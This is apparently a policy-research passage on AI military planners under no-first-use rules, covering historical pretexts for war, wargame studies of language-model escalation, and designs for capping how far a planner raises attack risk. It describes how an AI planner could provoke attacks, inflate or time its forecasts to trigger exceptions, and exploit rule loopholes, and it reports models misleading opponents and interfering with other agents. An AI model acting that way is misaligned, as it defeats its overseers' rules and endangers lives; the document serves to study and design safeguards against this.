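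### The Sèvres agreement, 1956

An ally can also supply the grounds for using force. Israel did so for Britain and France in 1956, although they claimed to be separating the Israeli and Egyptian armies and protecting the Suez Canal, not pre-empting an attack on themselves.

In July of that year, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which was mostly in British and French hands. Both governments wanted to retake the canal and bring Nasser down. However, Egypt had attacked nobody and kept the ships moving. From 22 to 24 October, British, French and Israeli representatives met secretly in a villa at Sèvres, outside Paris, and agreed on a timetable:

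- On the evening of 29 October, Israel would launch a large attack on Egyptian forces, aiming to reach the canal zone the next day.
- On 30 October, Britain and France would call on both sides to stop fighting and withdraw ten miles from the canal. Egypt would also have to let British and French troops occupy key positions there.
- If Egypt had not agreed within twelve hours, Britain and France would attack it early on 31 October.

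The negotiators argued over how big the Israeli attack had to be. The British insisted on a real act of war, because a border raid would not have justified an invasion. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, did not want his country to take the blame and face Egypt's bombers alone. General Moshe Dayan suggested dropping paratroopers near the Mitla Pass, about 30 miles from the canal. The landing would be close enough to look like a threat to shipping, but Israel could still call the operation a raid if its partners backed out.

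Israel attacked on schedule, and the ultimatum followed. Most Israeli forces were still far from the ten-mile line, so the ultimatum allowed them to keep advancing but required Egypt to retreat on its own soil. Nasser refused, as the planners had expected, and British aircraft began bombing on the evening of 31 October.

The fighting that Britain and France gave as their reason was real, and so was the danger to shipping, but British ministers lied about how the fighting had started. Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd told the House of Commons that there had been no prior agreement with Israel, and in December Prime Minister Anthony Eden denied knowing that Israel would attack. Eden had tried to have every copy of the protocol destroyed, but Israel kept its own.

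The pretext failed anyway. On 2 November the UN General Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. The United States, which Britain had most needed to convince, refused to support the pound while the operation continued, and Britain halted the attack on 6 November. Japan's critics in 1931 had no comparable leverage over Japan. Suspicion of a pretext seems to matter most when a sceptical outsider can penalise the attacker before the attack has succeeded.

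An order that only forbade British forces to start a war with Egypt would not have stopped the plan, because Israel started the war. The order would also have had to forbid arranging for someone else to attack.

### Rubio's explanation for the strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 2 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave reporters a reason that depended on a third party, Israel. According to RFE/RL's *Rubio Defends Iran Strikes, Warns 'Hardest Hits' Still To Come*, he said the US government knew Israel was going to act, that this would bring an attack on American forces, and that waiting for that attack would have meant more casualties. ABC News' *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026) reported that he called the threat "imminent" on this basis.

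On this account, the expected Iranian attack would have been a response to an Israeli attack that had not yet happened. Rubio's point about casualties is common in arguments for pre-emption. He also said the operation "had to happen, no matter what", so the Israeli plan may explain the timing of the operation better than the decision to launch it.

Iran fired missiles at US bases in several Gulf states, as RFE/RL reported, and there were casualties at some of them. But by then the United States had attacked Iran, so this doesn't show what Iran would have done after an attack by Israel alone. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran didn't fire on an American base until the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, though it might have chosen differently in 2026.

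#### The administration's other reasons

Rubio's account remained the official line for about a day. Bruneau (2026) reported that President Trump and his team hurried to regain control of the story on 3 March. Asked whether Israel had forced his hand, Trump said that he might have forced Israel's. He added that in his opinion Iran was "going to attack first", according to AlterNet's *Marco Rubio 'ate his own words' after Trump contradicted him*. Trump's claim was about an Iranian first strike, whereas Rubio had described retaliation. The Arms Control Association noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also suggested that Iran was planning pre-emptive strikes, and that its missiles and drones would shield an attempt at nuclear blackmail.

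Kellman and Amiri (2026), in *Former Trump official on White House's 'challenge' with standard practice*, collected further reasons from the same week, including Iran's nuclear programme and its support for armed groups. They also reported that officials privately told congressional staff on 1 March that US intelligence did not suggest Iran was preparing to strike first. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also said he had seen no evidence of such a plan, according to JNS.

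The formal legal case moved away from imminence. In a letter to the UN Security Council on 10 March, the United States described the strikes as self-defence and as the collective self-defence of Israel (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*). On 21 April, the State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, issued a longer statement, which appears in full in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States did not rely on a theory of imminence because the armed conflict that it and Israel were in with Iran had never ended. In an ongoing conflict, he argued, a state need not show that an attack is imminent each time it uses force.

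Rubinstein thought that governments judging whether an attack is imminent should weigh the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the danger of ballistic missiles, the conduct of the state concerned (the adversary) and the likelihood of other chances to reduce the threat. This is close to Milanovic's broader sense of imminence.

#### The critics

In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, criticized the theory of an ongoing conflict. He pointed out that Trump had announced the official end of the June 2025 war, and argued that Rubinstein had confused the rules for conduct during a conflict with the rules for resorting to force. Under the rules for conduct, capturing a single soldier can be enough to create an armed conflict. If that removed the need to justify later attacks, a government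 would hardly ever have to justify one. Finucane wrote that nobody would excuse Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine on the ground that the two countries had been in conflict since 2014. Rubinstein's theory would be very convenient for a planner under a no-first-use rule, because an old exchange of fire in the valley could permit a new war.

The other main difficulty is that talks were still under way. Omani mediators had reported progress, and technical discussions were due the following week. Fair Observer contrasted this with Webster's requirement that there be no moment for deliberation. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, writing in Just Security, saw a broad consensus forming among international lawyers that neither the United States nor Israel had faced an actual or imminent armed attack. The United States itself had joined the Security Council in condemning Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor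 in 1981. Finucane recalled in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the United States held then that military capacity alone could not justify defensive force.

### Double pre-emption

The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich criticized Rubio's reasoning in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*. He imagines that Isabella is threatening to attack Ira, and that Ira says he will shoot Usa if Isabella attacks, and he asks whether Usa may shoot Ira first.

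Usa must correctly predict both that Isabella will attack and that Ira will carry out his threat. If each is 80% likely, the chance that Usa is in danger is only 64%. Lieblich thinks this double uncertainty is probably enough for the law to reject the argument, since states already abuse ordinary pre-emption.

Setting the uncertainty aside, he thinks Usa might be justified if she has no ties to Isabella or Ira and Isabella's attack is lawful. If the attack is unlawful, whom Usa should stop is less clear. Isabella would start the chain of wrongs, but Ira is the one threatening an innocent person. Usa might be entitled to act against either, though her motives become suspect if she simply prefers one of them.

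In Lieblich's view, the argument fails if Usa is helping Isabella, because she can't claim self-defence against the response to an attack she is contributing to. She must first withdraw her help, and if she has influence over Isabella, she must use it to dissuade her from attacking. Lieblich applied this to the United States, which had planned the operation with Israel for months and was by far Israel's largest arms supplier. Kellman and Amiri reported that an Israeli military official also described close joint planning.

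Joint planning is strong evidence against Rubio's legal argument, but neither it nor any other public evidence shows that anyone arranged the Israeli attack to create a threat from Iran. Lieblich suspects the argument was aimed at Congress, which the administration had bypassed. Rubio had reportedly made a similar case to congressional leaders in a secret meeting before the attack, so he didn't invent it afterwards.

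Lieblich's precondition is more useful than the imminence standard for stopping a planner that creates its own emergency. Britain and France would have failed it at once in 1956. The valley planner would fail it too, as long as someone knew the patrols' purpose. The precondition is harder to apply to a government that hears of an ally's plan and says nothing, because outsiders have to guess how much influence that government had.

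### What an AI planner could do with the exception

Suppose the officials in the valley case allow their system to fire first if an attack is imminent. The system could move its own guns forward and hold exercises at the hour when a real assault would begin. The other government might respond by bringing up ammunition and clearing civilians from the border. These are sensible precautions, but armies also take them before attacking, so the system could report them accurately and still make an attack look imminent.

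The system would probably also produce the forecast that officials use to decide whether the exception applies. If they set the threshold at a 90% probability of attack, the system can try to reach it by making an attack more likely or by only inflating its estimate. Even an honest estimate could mislead the officials if it assumes that the system will continue its exercises. They would need to ask for a second forecast of what the adversary would do if the system pulled back and answered the adversary's letters.

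Under the broader reading of imminence, leaving the letters unanswered would also help the planner, because the "last chance" to stop an attack comes sooner if the planner has let the other chances lapse. The planner can also wait to report the danger until its superiors have ten minutes left to decide. They would then have no moment for deliberation, as Webster required, because the planner had delayed.

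A planner with an ally has even more options. It could give the ally target data, refuel the ally's aircraft, or fail to object when the ally describes plans to attack. It could then list the adversary's expected retaliation as an imminent threat to its own side. None of these steps would violate orders that restrict only the system's own fire.

### What removing the exception would cost

The officials could avoid all this by allowing force only after an attack. China's nuclear pledge and the strict reading of Article 51 already work this way.

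Removing the exception would do little harm in the valley. Absorbing the first blow lowers the value of the war by 20, and the adversary attacks only 2% of the time if the planner waits. The average loss is therefore at most 0.4, even if the planner would otherwise have spotted every real attack in time. If the first blow lowered the value by 1,000, because it destroyed an air force or a city, that limit would rise to 20. Israel's strike in 1967 wrecked most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a few hours, and a government that expects a similar strike won't readily agree to a rule that makes it wait.

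Historically, states seem to have seldom needed the exception. Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars in a century, although that count leaves out states that waited and suffered for it. Israel waited in 1973, survived, and received American arms during the war, but its early losses were heavy.

A planner that has to wait for the adversary to strike can also do much to limit the damage, by dispersing its aircraft, moving people into shelters and shooting down missiles in flight. These measures make it less dangerous to give up the pre-emption exception, though the adversary may read some of them as preparations for an attack. Nuclear powers can promise not to strike first largely because enough of their weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate.

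In a border dispute like the one in the valley, the benefits of removing the exception seem to outweigh the drawbacks. If a single strike could decide the war, a government will probably keep some form of the exception. It could still bar the AI system from invoking it and leave the decision to people who see the raw warning data and know what their own side and its allies did in the weeks before.

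## What AI models do in simulated crises

A planner has to predict its opponent, mislead it, and find permitted moves to use against it in order to provoke a first strike. It also has to be inclined to do so. Researchers have tested language models for most of these traits, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a model a no-first-use rule and counts how often it provokes its opponent.

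*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, had models play eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models, and later games are more informative.

### Payne's nuclear crises

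In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They picked from 30 verbal descriptions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these on a scale up to 1,000, which the players couldn't see.

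At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The list of available actions included eight concessions, but no player chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any player chose was a return to the starting position, which players took 45 times, about 7% of the time.

Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one, to represent accidents. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a wider nuclear campaign, which were both close enough to all-out war for a single accident to cause it.

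GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when the scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. Its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175, which is nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A model that seems restrained in open-ended games may still behave differently under a deadline.

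### Forecasts and false signals

In the open-ended games, forecasts missed the opponent's actual move by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini, which is fairly good on such a long scale. But the forecasts were poor when an opponent abruptly changed course. On the last turn of one game, Gemini forecast a large conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's pattern of threatening more than it carried out, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign.

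A provoker needs to foresee when a patient opponent will stop being patient. These models would probably have timed a provocation poorly, although a planner who can easily try provocations on many nights doesn't need good timing.

The models were better at misleading each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At the middle of the scale, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, and near the top 60% did. Its opponents could see its record but didn't adjust.

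A few of the players' private notes come close to describing provocation as a strategy. According to one, a moderate opening move would keep the other side uncertain and might make it overreact. According to another, an accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate one, because the opponent couldn't tell them apart. These are isolated remarks in about 780,000 words of reasoning. Any player could also strike first at any time, so none had to be attacked before it could strike.

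The games also suggest how an AI adversary would respond to provocation. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and Payne found that crossing a nuclear threshold typically drew counter-escalation. But much depended on the model. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and was over by turn 7. If the government across the valley also used an AI planner, its choice of model might matter more than where the patrols went.

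### Training data or objectives

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the text that models learn from. Nuclear strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve, but much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts rarely become training data.

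League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of the objective they are given. The two analysts, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

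That last instruction is very close to the valley planner's orders. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They concede that they don't know which difference mattered. To find out, they propose running a few hundred games with one fixed version of one model and a single scenario, varying only whether players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a list.

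Two larger studies from August 2026 offer some indirect evidence. In one, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models what a real country should do. They put every version of every scenario to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended actual use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

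Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got very different results from some of the models that Jensen and colleagues had tested. He gave nine models the last move in a game between Alpha, which had nuclear weapons, and Beta, which had none and could not retaliate. The prompt told them that Alpha's leaders expected to win. Of the models used in both studies, GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version, and DeepSeek V3.2 in at least 83%. So a model can look cautious in one set-up and reckless in another, which supports League and Dawson. The evidence isn't conclusive, because launching against an opponent that cannot retaliate is also a much easier choice than launching in their scenarios.

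Touchent's main result suggests that training matters as well. He kept the game and its objective the same but translated the prompt. When Alpha was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the sides were level, the rate fell from 93% to 17%. He then tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the model's reasoning was responsible, using the version in which Alpha was winning:

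| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of reasoning had the larger effect. The instruction to reason in English also raised the launch rate on the English prompt from 40% to 93%, although it didn't change the objective. Touchent suspects that Japanese text carries stronger associations with the human cost of nuclear war, but he couldn't inspect the training data. Most of the models that launched nearly every time in English did so in every language.

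Both explanations are probably partly right. An order to win gives a model a reason to escalate, and its training affects how readily it acts on that reason. Small samples can't show much more than this. In the benchmark, a model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so results from a handful of games could easily be misleading.

### What instructions and penalties change

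Simple changes to how a model is run can reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the game from the 2024 study with a small Mistral model. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking it to think privately about de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They tested only this model and ran each version only ten times.

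In another prompt, they asked the model to reduce the chance of "unintended and undesired adversary responses", which lowered the score by 28%. That wording would do little to restrain the valley planner, because the planner intends and desires the adversary's response.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland and uses a measure better suited to studying provocation. Its escalation rate counts military posturing, economic pressure, harsher rhetoric and withdrawal from an alliance, all of which a no-first-use rule would normally allow. Describing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced these moves. If a model takes a no-first-use rule as a sign that its superiors want calm, the rule might have a similar effect and prevent some provocations that its wording doesn't cover.

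A model may also break a rule instead of finding a way around it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises and found that all three models he tested chose civilian targets, which violates the laws of war. Llama 3.1 did so about 3.5 times per game and Gemini 2.5 about 0.9 times. Any test of a no-first-use rule would have to count violations as well as workarounds.

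Models sometimes choose not to fire first even when no one has ordered them to hold back. In the simulated discussions in Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024), players based on GPT-3.5 almost always chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" as their first option. They were choosing from a list, so the result doesn't show whether they would have tried to provoke the adversary into firing.

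#### An escalation penalty in the Arctic

The closest thing to a test of a no-first-use rule is a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior officers played against an older ChatGPT model acting as Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The model scored its options with a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

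The model stayed below open conflict for all five turns but kept up the pressure. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the United Nations and halted exports of Arctic oil. It also released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. Earlier, it had invented a legal basis for Russia's presence, which left the attachés arguing over how to respond.

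This looks like a planner finding the nearest unblocked strategy, and the footage resembles a staged attack. But there was only one game, with no version without the penalty for comparison, and the model was playing a country known for such methods. The penalty also counted NATO retaliation against the model, so unlike the valley planner, it had a reason to avoid being attacked. Experts on Russia complained that the model left out the deliberately provocative displays they expected, such as aggressive flights and nuclear threats.

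### Permitted actions against other agents

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from office software. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gave pairs of AI agents separate tasks on a shared system. The system allowed each agent to interfere with the other's work, but its assignment covered only its own. No agent interfered unless its list of possible actions included interfering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 trials where the agents were competing and the list included interfering and stated its benefit. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 trials, mostly citing the harm to the other agent.

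A staff planning tool that lists courses of action with their expected results would create much the same conditions. If the list includes a patrol close to the sentry post and shows how it improves the chances of winning the whole valley, a model may be more likely to pick it than to think of it unprompted. The refusals by newer models are encouraging, but those models refused to interfere with a colleague's work, which is more obviously wrong than sending a patrol along one's own side of a border.

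Kanchi also tested software that blocked agents from acting outside their assignments. It stopped all the interference, but an agent could still hold the other back by exaggerating the urgency of its own task, which it was allowed to update. A no-first-use rule has the same weakness, because it forbids a state from striking first but not from provoking its adversary to do so.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could change another agent's decisions when told to persuade, deceive or coerce it. In tasks where one agent reviewed another's proposals, deception worked best and coercion worked least well. Because the agents were following instructions, the results measure their ability to use these tactics, not their inclination to do so. The tests also measured success by whether the other agent agreed, whereas a provoker may succeed with a threat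 that hardens the other side's resistance.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model in simple repeated games against an opponent that was also learning. The model learned to lead its opponent into choices it could exploit. One of the games was Chicken, in which each player can swerve or drive straight on, and a player does best when the other swerves. The model therefore had a reason to make its opponent back down. A model trying to provoke a first strike would need to make its opponent attack, and nobody has shown that the same training would teach this.

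### The missing experiment

A direct test would put one model in one scenario, such as the valley dispute, with orders to settle it on favourable terms. In half the games, the orders would also forbid the model to fire first. Researchers would then compare how often it made provocative moves with and without the rule.

They would need a third group of games to find out why the model made those moves. In this group the rule would apply, but after an attack the model could only push the attacker back over the line. If models behave as the payoff model assumes, the three groups should differ:

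| Orders | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| No rule | Strikes first |
| No first use, with a full war permitted after an attack | Provokes |
| No first use, with only enough force permitted to push the attacker back | Waits |

The results could easily turn out otherwise. If the rule makes the model more cautious in general, provocative moves would become rarer in both groups that have the rule. If provocative moves became more common in both groups, the model would probably be using them to pressure the adversary instead of using force, not to get permission for a war.

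Comparing the total number of provocative moves in games with and without a no-first-use rule would be misleading. Without the rule, a model might attack on the second day and have no time left to provoke anyone, so the rule would appear to cause provocation even if it only made the games longer. Comparing only the first turn would be fairer, because every game reaches it.

The simulated adversary must also be able to panic and strike first, but if another language model plays it, the result may depend on that model's tendencies. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns of a related problem in games where a model also decides what happens, because the referee's wording can escalate the crisis. Researchers could avoid both problems by fixing in advance how much each move raises the probability of attack and giving the player enough information to estimate it. They could then score each move by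 the risk it created, whether or not the adversary attacked. They should also include pairs of moves that are equally useful but differ in risk, such as a daytime patrol at a distance and a night patrol beside the post that yield the same information. If a model repeatedly chose the night patrol, it would be hard to argue that it was only gathering information.

The researchers should also run the games with and without a list of moves, because a list that includes provocation may suggest it to the model. Deadlines and the language the model reasons in would be worth varying later, since both changed the results considerably in the other studies.

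None of this would be very expensive. Suppose a model opens with a provocative move in 20% of games without the rule and 35% with it. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 140 games in each group, or about 420 across all three. League and Dawson already have a few hundred games in mind for their own study and could add a no-first-use rule to it.

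## Can a rule limit how much a planner raises the risk of attack?

If a planner provokes an adversary, officials could rewrite its orders to address the outcome instead of who shoots first. They could penalise every war, cap how far a move may raise the probability of attack, or stop giving the planner credit for wars that an attack brings about. The valley figures show where each design fails. As before, a war after an attack is worth 80 and the status quo is worth 30. Provoking the adversary subtracts 5 and raises the probability of attack from 0.02 to 0.40.

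### Penalising every war

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty whenever a war breaks out, whoever starts it. A penalty of 50 makes a war worth no more than peace, so the planner no longer gains by provoking one. The officials don't have to define provocation or guess at the planner's motives.

But the penalty also gives the planner a reason to give way. Suppose the other government demands the whole valley, and handing it over would leave the planner with 10. If the penalty is 1,000, a war is worth −920, and the planner does better to surrender once the chance of an attack passes 2.1%, which is barely above the chance in normal times. An adversary that knew about the penalty could therefore take the valley by making a threat that seemed very unlikely to be carried out.

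A penalty between 50 and 70 is safer. It removes the motive to provoke, and the planner still prefers a war to losing the whole valley. But the adversary can demand less than the whole valley. With a penalty of 60, a war is worth 20 to the planner. If the adversary demands one field worth 1, the planner does better to concede once the chance that refusing will lead to an attack exceeds 10%, and the adversary can then demand the next field.

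The officials also need to know how much the planner expects to gain from a war. If the planner finds a better war plan that raises this value to 120, a war is worth twice as much as peace even after a penalty of 60, so the planner again has a reason to provoke an attack.

After a real attack, the planner might surrender to avoid the penalty. The officials can prevent this by applying the penalty when the attack happens, whatever the planner does next. Fighting back would then add nothing to the penalty. The planner would still gain by hiding the attack, whereas the officers at Mukden faked one.

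### Capping the rise in attack probability

A cap applies only to the planner's own contribution to the risk, which is

P(attack | do(move)) − P(attack | do(baseline))

The baseline is the course of action the officials compare the move with. The do() notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the move from outside, regardless of what would normally have led to it. This matters because commanders tend to send patrols when a border is already tense, so attacks would be more common on nights with patrols even if the patrols had no effect.

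A cap of 0.05 forbids the valley provocation, which raises the attack probability by 0.38. Unlike a war penalty, the cap doesn't reward surrender, because an attack the adversary makes for its own reasons doesn't count against the planner. But the planner still benefits from a war, so it will raise the probability as far as the cap allows. A move that adds 0.05 without any other loss raises its expected payoff by 2.5.

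The planner can also divide the provocation into eight steps that each raise the probability of attack by 0.0475. Every step passes if the officials compare it only with the situation just before it, but together the steps raise the probability to 0.40, so the officials need to keep a running total of the increases.

AI researchers have faced a version of this problem when trying to limit the side effects of an AI system's actions. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) also compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. But it penalizes every step, so eight small penalties add up, whereas a cap imposes no penalty on a step below the limit.

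If the officials keep a running total of the risk the planner adds, they could let reassuring moves cancel earlier increases but never take the total below zero. The planner would then have a reason to repair a provocation it had made by mistake, but it couldn't send friendly letters in the spring to offset patrols it planned for the autumn.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) proposes a similar limit for AI systems in general. A predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm, and a guardrail blocks any output that raises that probability too far above its level if the system gave no answer. The paper also sets a threshold for the deployed system as a whole. It offers requirements and proofs but does not present a finished system.

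They measure the rise in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). This scale would work badly in the valley, because a limit that lets the chance of attack rise from 0.02 to 0.07 also lets it rise from 0.40 to 0.71. The planner could therefore add the most risk when the crisis was already serious.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline decides which moves count as raising the risk at all. Four choices are possible, and the first three come from the research on side effects:

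| Baseline | What could go wrong in the valley |
|---|---|
| The situation when the planner took over | The planner has to answer for changes it didn't cause, such as a hawk winning an election across the border |
| What would have happened if the planner had never acted | Leaving letters unanswered counts as doing nothing |
| What would happen if the planner did nothing now | Patrols already under standing orders become part of the baseline |
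| A set routine of patrols and replies | Officials have to write the routine and keep it up to date |

Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines on agents in small grid worlds. In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent penalized for changes from the starting situation took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would have been an irreversible change. A planner with a similar baseline might try to rig the election across the border.

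Inaction isn't always harmless either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an AI system driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. In the valley, silence is one of the planner's methods of provocation, so treating it as neutral would be a mistake.

Delayed effects are another difficulty. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, comparing the agent's action with doing nothing at that later moment shows no difference, because the vase breaks either way. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by projecting the effects of both acting and doing nothing into the future. A military forecast would have to do the same, since a new road to the border in March might not provoke an attack until the summer.

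A set routine seems the best choice for the valley. It could require the planner to answer letters within two days, patrol at the usual distance and hold exercises out of earshot. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always feasible. This is probably easier than usual on a quiet border with years of established practice, but it would be much harder in a new crisis with no routine to copy.

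### Forecasting errors

To apply a cap of 0.05, officials would have to distinguish an attack probability of 0.02 from one of 0.07. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference from past cases, they would need about 270 comparable crises with the move and 270 without it. No border has had that many, so the officials would depend on judgment or a model.

A planner can also exploit forecasting errors without falsifying anything. Suppose a patrol really adds 0.10 to the attack probability, but forecasts of the rise typically miss by 0.04 in either direction. About one forecast in ten will then fall below the 0.05 limit. If the planner draws up twenty equally dangerous patrol routes and the errors are independent, it has about an 89% chance of finding one that passes. The officials could demand a safety margin or count how many routes the planner tried.

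They could also have a separate predictor make the forecasts instead of the planner. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. This would address a planner's temptation to understate the risk, but it would not prevent honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, which Bengio and colleagues exclude from their safety argument. Mistakes about how a frightened government will react are likely to be of this kind.

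### Deterrence, weakness and the adversary's veto

Reinforcements can make a deliberate attack less likely and a panicked one more likely. Suppose extra troops would lower the attack probability by 0.10 under one theory and raise it by 0.10 under another. If the officials give the theories equal weight, the expected rise is zero and the rule allows the move, although it has an even chance of doing serious harm. If they require a move to pass under both theories, they will forbid most reinforcements, including some that would have prevented a war.

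Weakness can also raise the risk of attack. A planner that wants to be attacked might leave an important post almost empty, and the cap should count this as a rise in risk. But the cap could also stop a planner with good intentions from withdrawing troops. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of research on limiting side effects, describes how an agent may undo its earlier actions to return to a baseline, even if the reversal does harm. A planner that had wrongly reinforced a post could do harm by pulling everyone out overnight.

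The adversary can also exploit a cap by threatening war over any action it wants to block. If it announces that it will attack when the planner's side repairs a road, and the threat is believable enough to add 0.06 to the attack probability, the cap forbids the repair. The adversary could block a supply convoy or a local election in the same way.

A narrow list of exemptions, such as road repairs and the usual supply runs, would be better than exempting whatever a government has a right to do on its own territory. The valley planner's patrols and exercises all take place on its own side of the line, so the broader exemption would cover the provocation too. The officials should write the list before a crisis, because a planner could otherwise ask for an exemption whenever it found a promising provocation.

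### Does the adversary's choice break the causal chain?

A planner might object that it caused nothing, because the sentry decided to shoot. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, held that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link to an earlier person's act. A tired sentry who panics doesn't act that freely, so the planner would remain a cause of his shot. If a calm government used the patrols as an excuse to attack, the link would probably break. But Hart and Honoré also recognised that one person can induce another to act by giving him a reason.

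The law of war uses an even narrower test to decide when civilians lose their protection from attack. Under Red Cross guidance, the civilian's act must cause the harm in "one causal step" or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) explain in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* that planting a roadside bomb counts but assembling its components doesn't, even if the bomb couldn't exist without that work. If officials borrowed this test for a no-first-use rule, the rule would allow nearly every provocation, since the adversary always takes the last step.

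Recent formal work shows that an agent's responsibility depends heavily on whether one treats the other side's behaviour as fixed. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) holds an agent responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The valley planner could not have guaranteed peace, because the sentry might shoot even if the planner waits, so this test would clear it, along with almost every other provoker.

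Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, reach a different result by holding the others' behaviour fixed. They prove that, under a standard definition of causation, a group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group could have prevented it given how the others act. If the sentry shoots whenever patrols come close and only then, the planner could have prevented the shot by keeping its patrols away, so its patrols were a cause. The sentry's decision was also a cause.

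This seems the better approach for a planner, but some researchers object to predicting free choices. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, measure responsibility by how far a choice raises the probability of harm, which is also what a cap limits. But they generally refuse to assign probabilities to other agents' acts, because they regard every agent as having free will and want to stop people from escaping responsibility with a convenient calculation.

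The difficulty of forecasting a free choice is a good reason not to let the planner excuse itself by saying that the sentry probably wouldn't shoot, but it's a weaker reason to abandon the cap. The planner chose the patrols because it predicted that they would raise the attack probability to 0.40, so it can hardly claim that nobody can make such a forecast.

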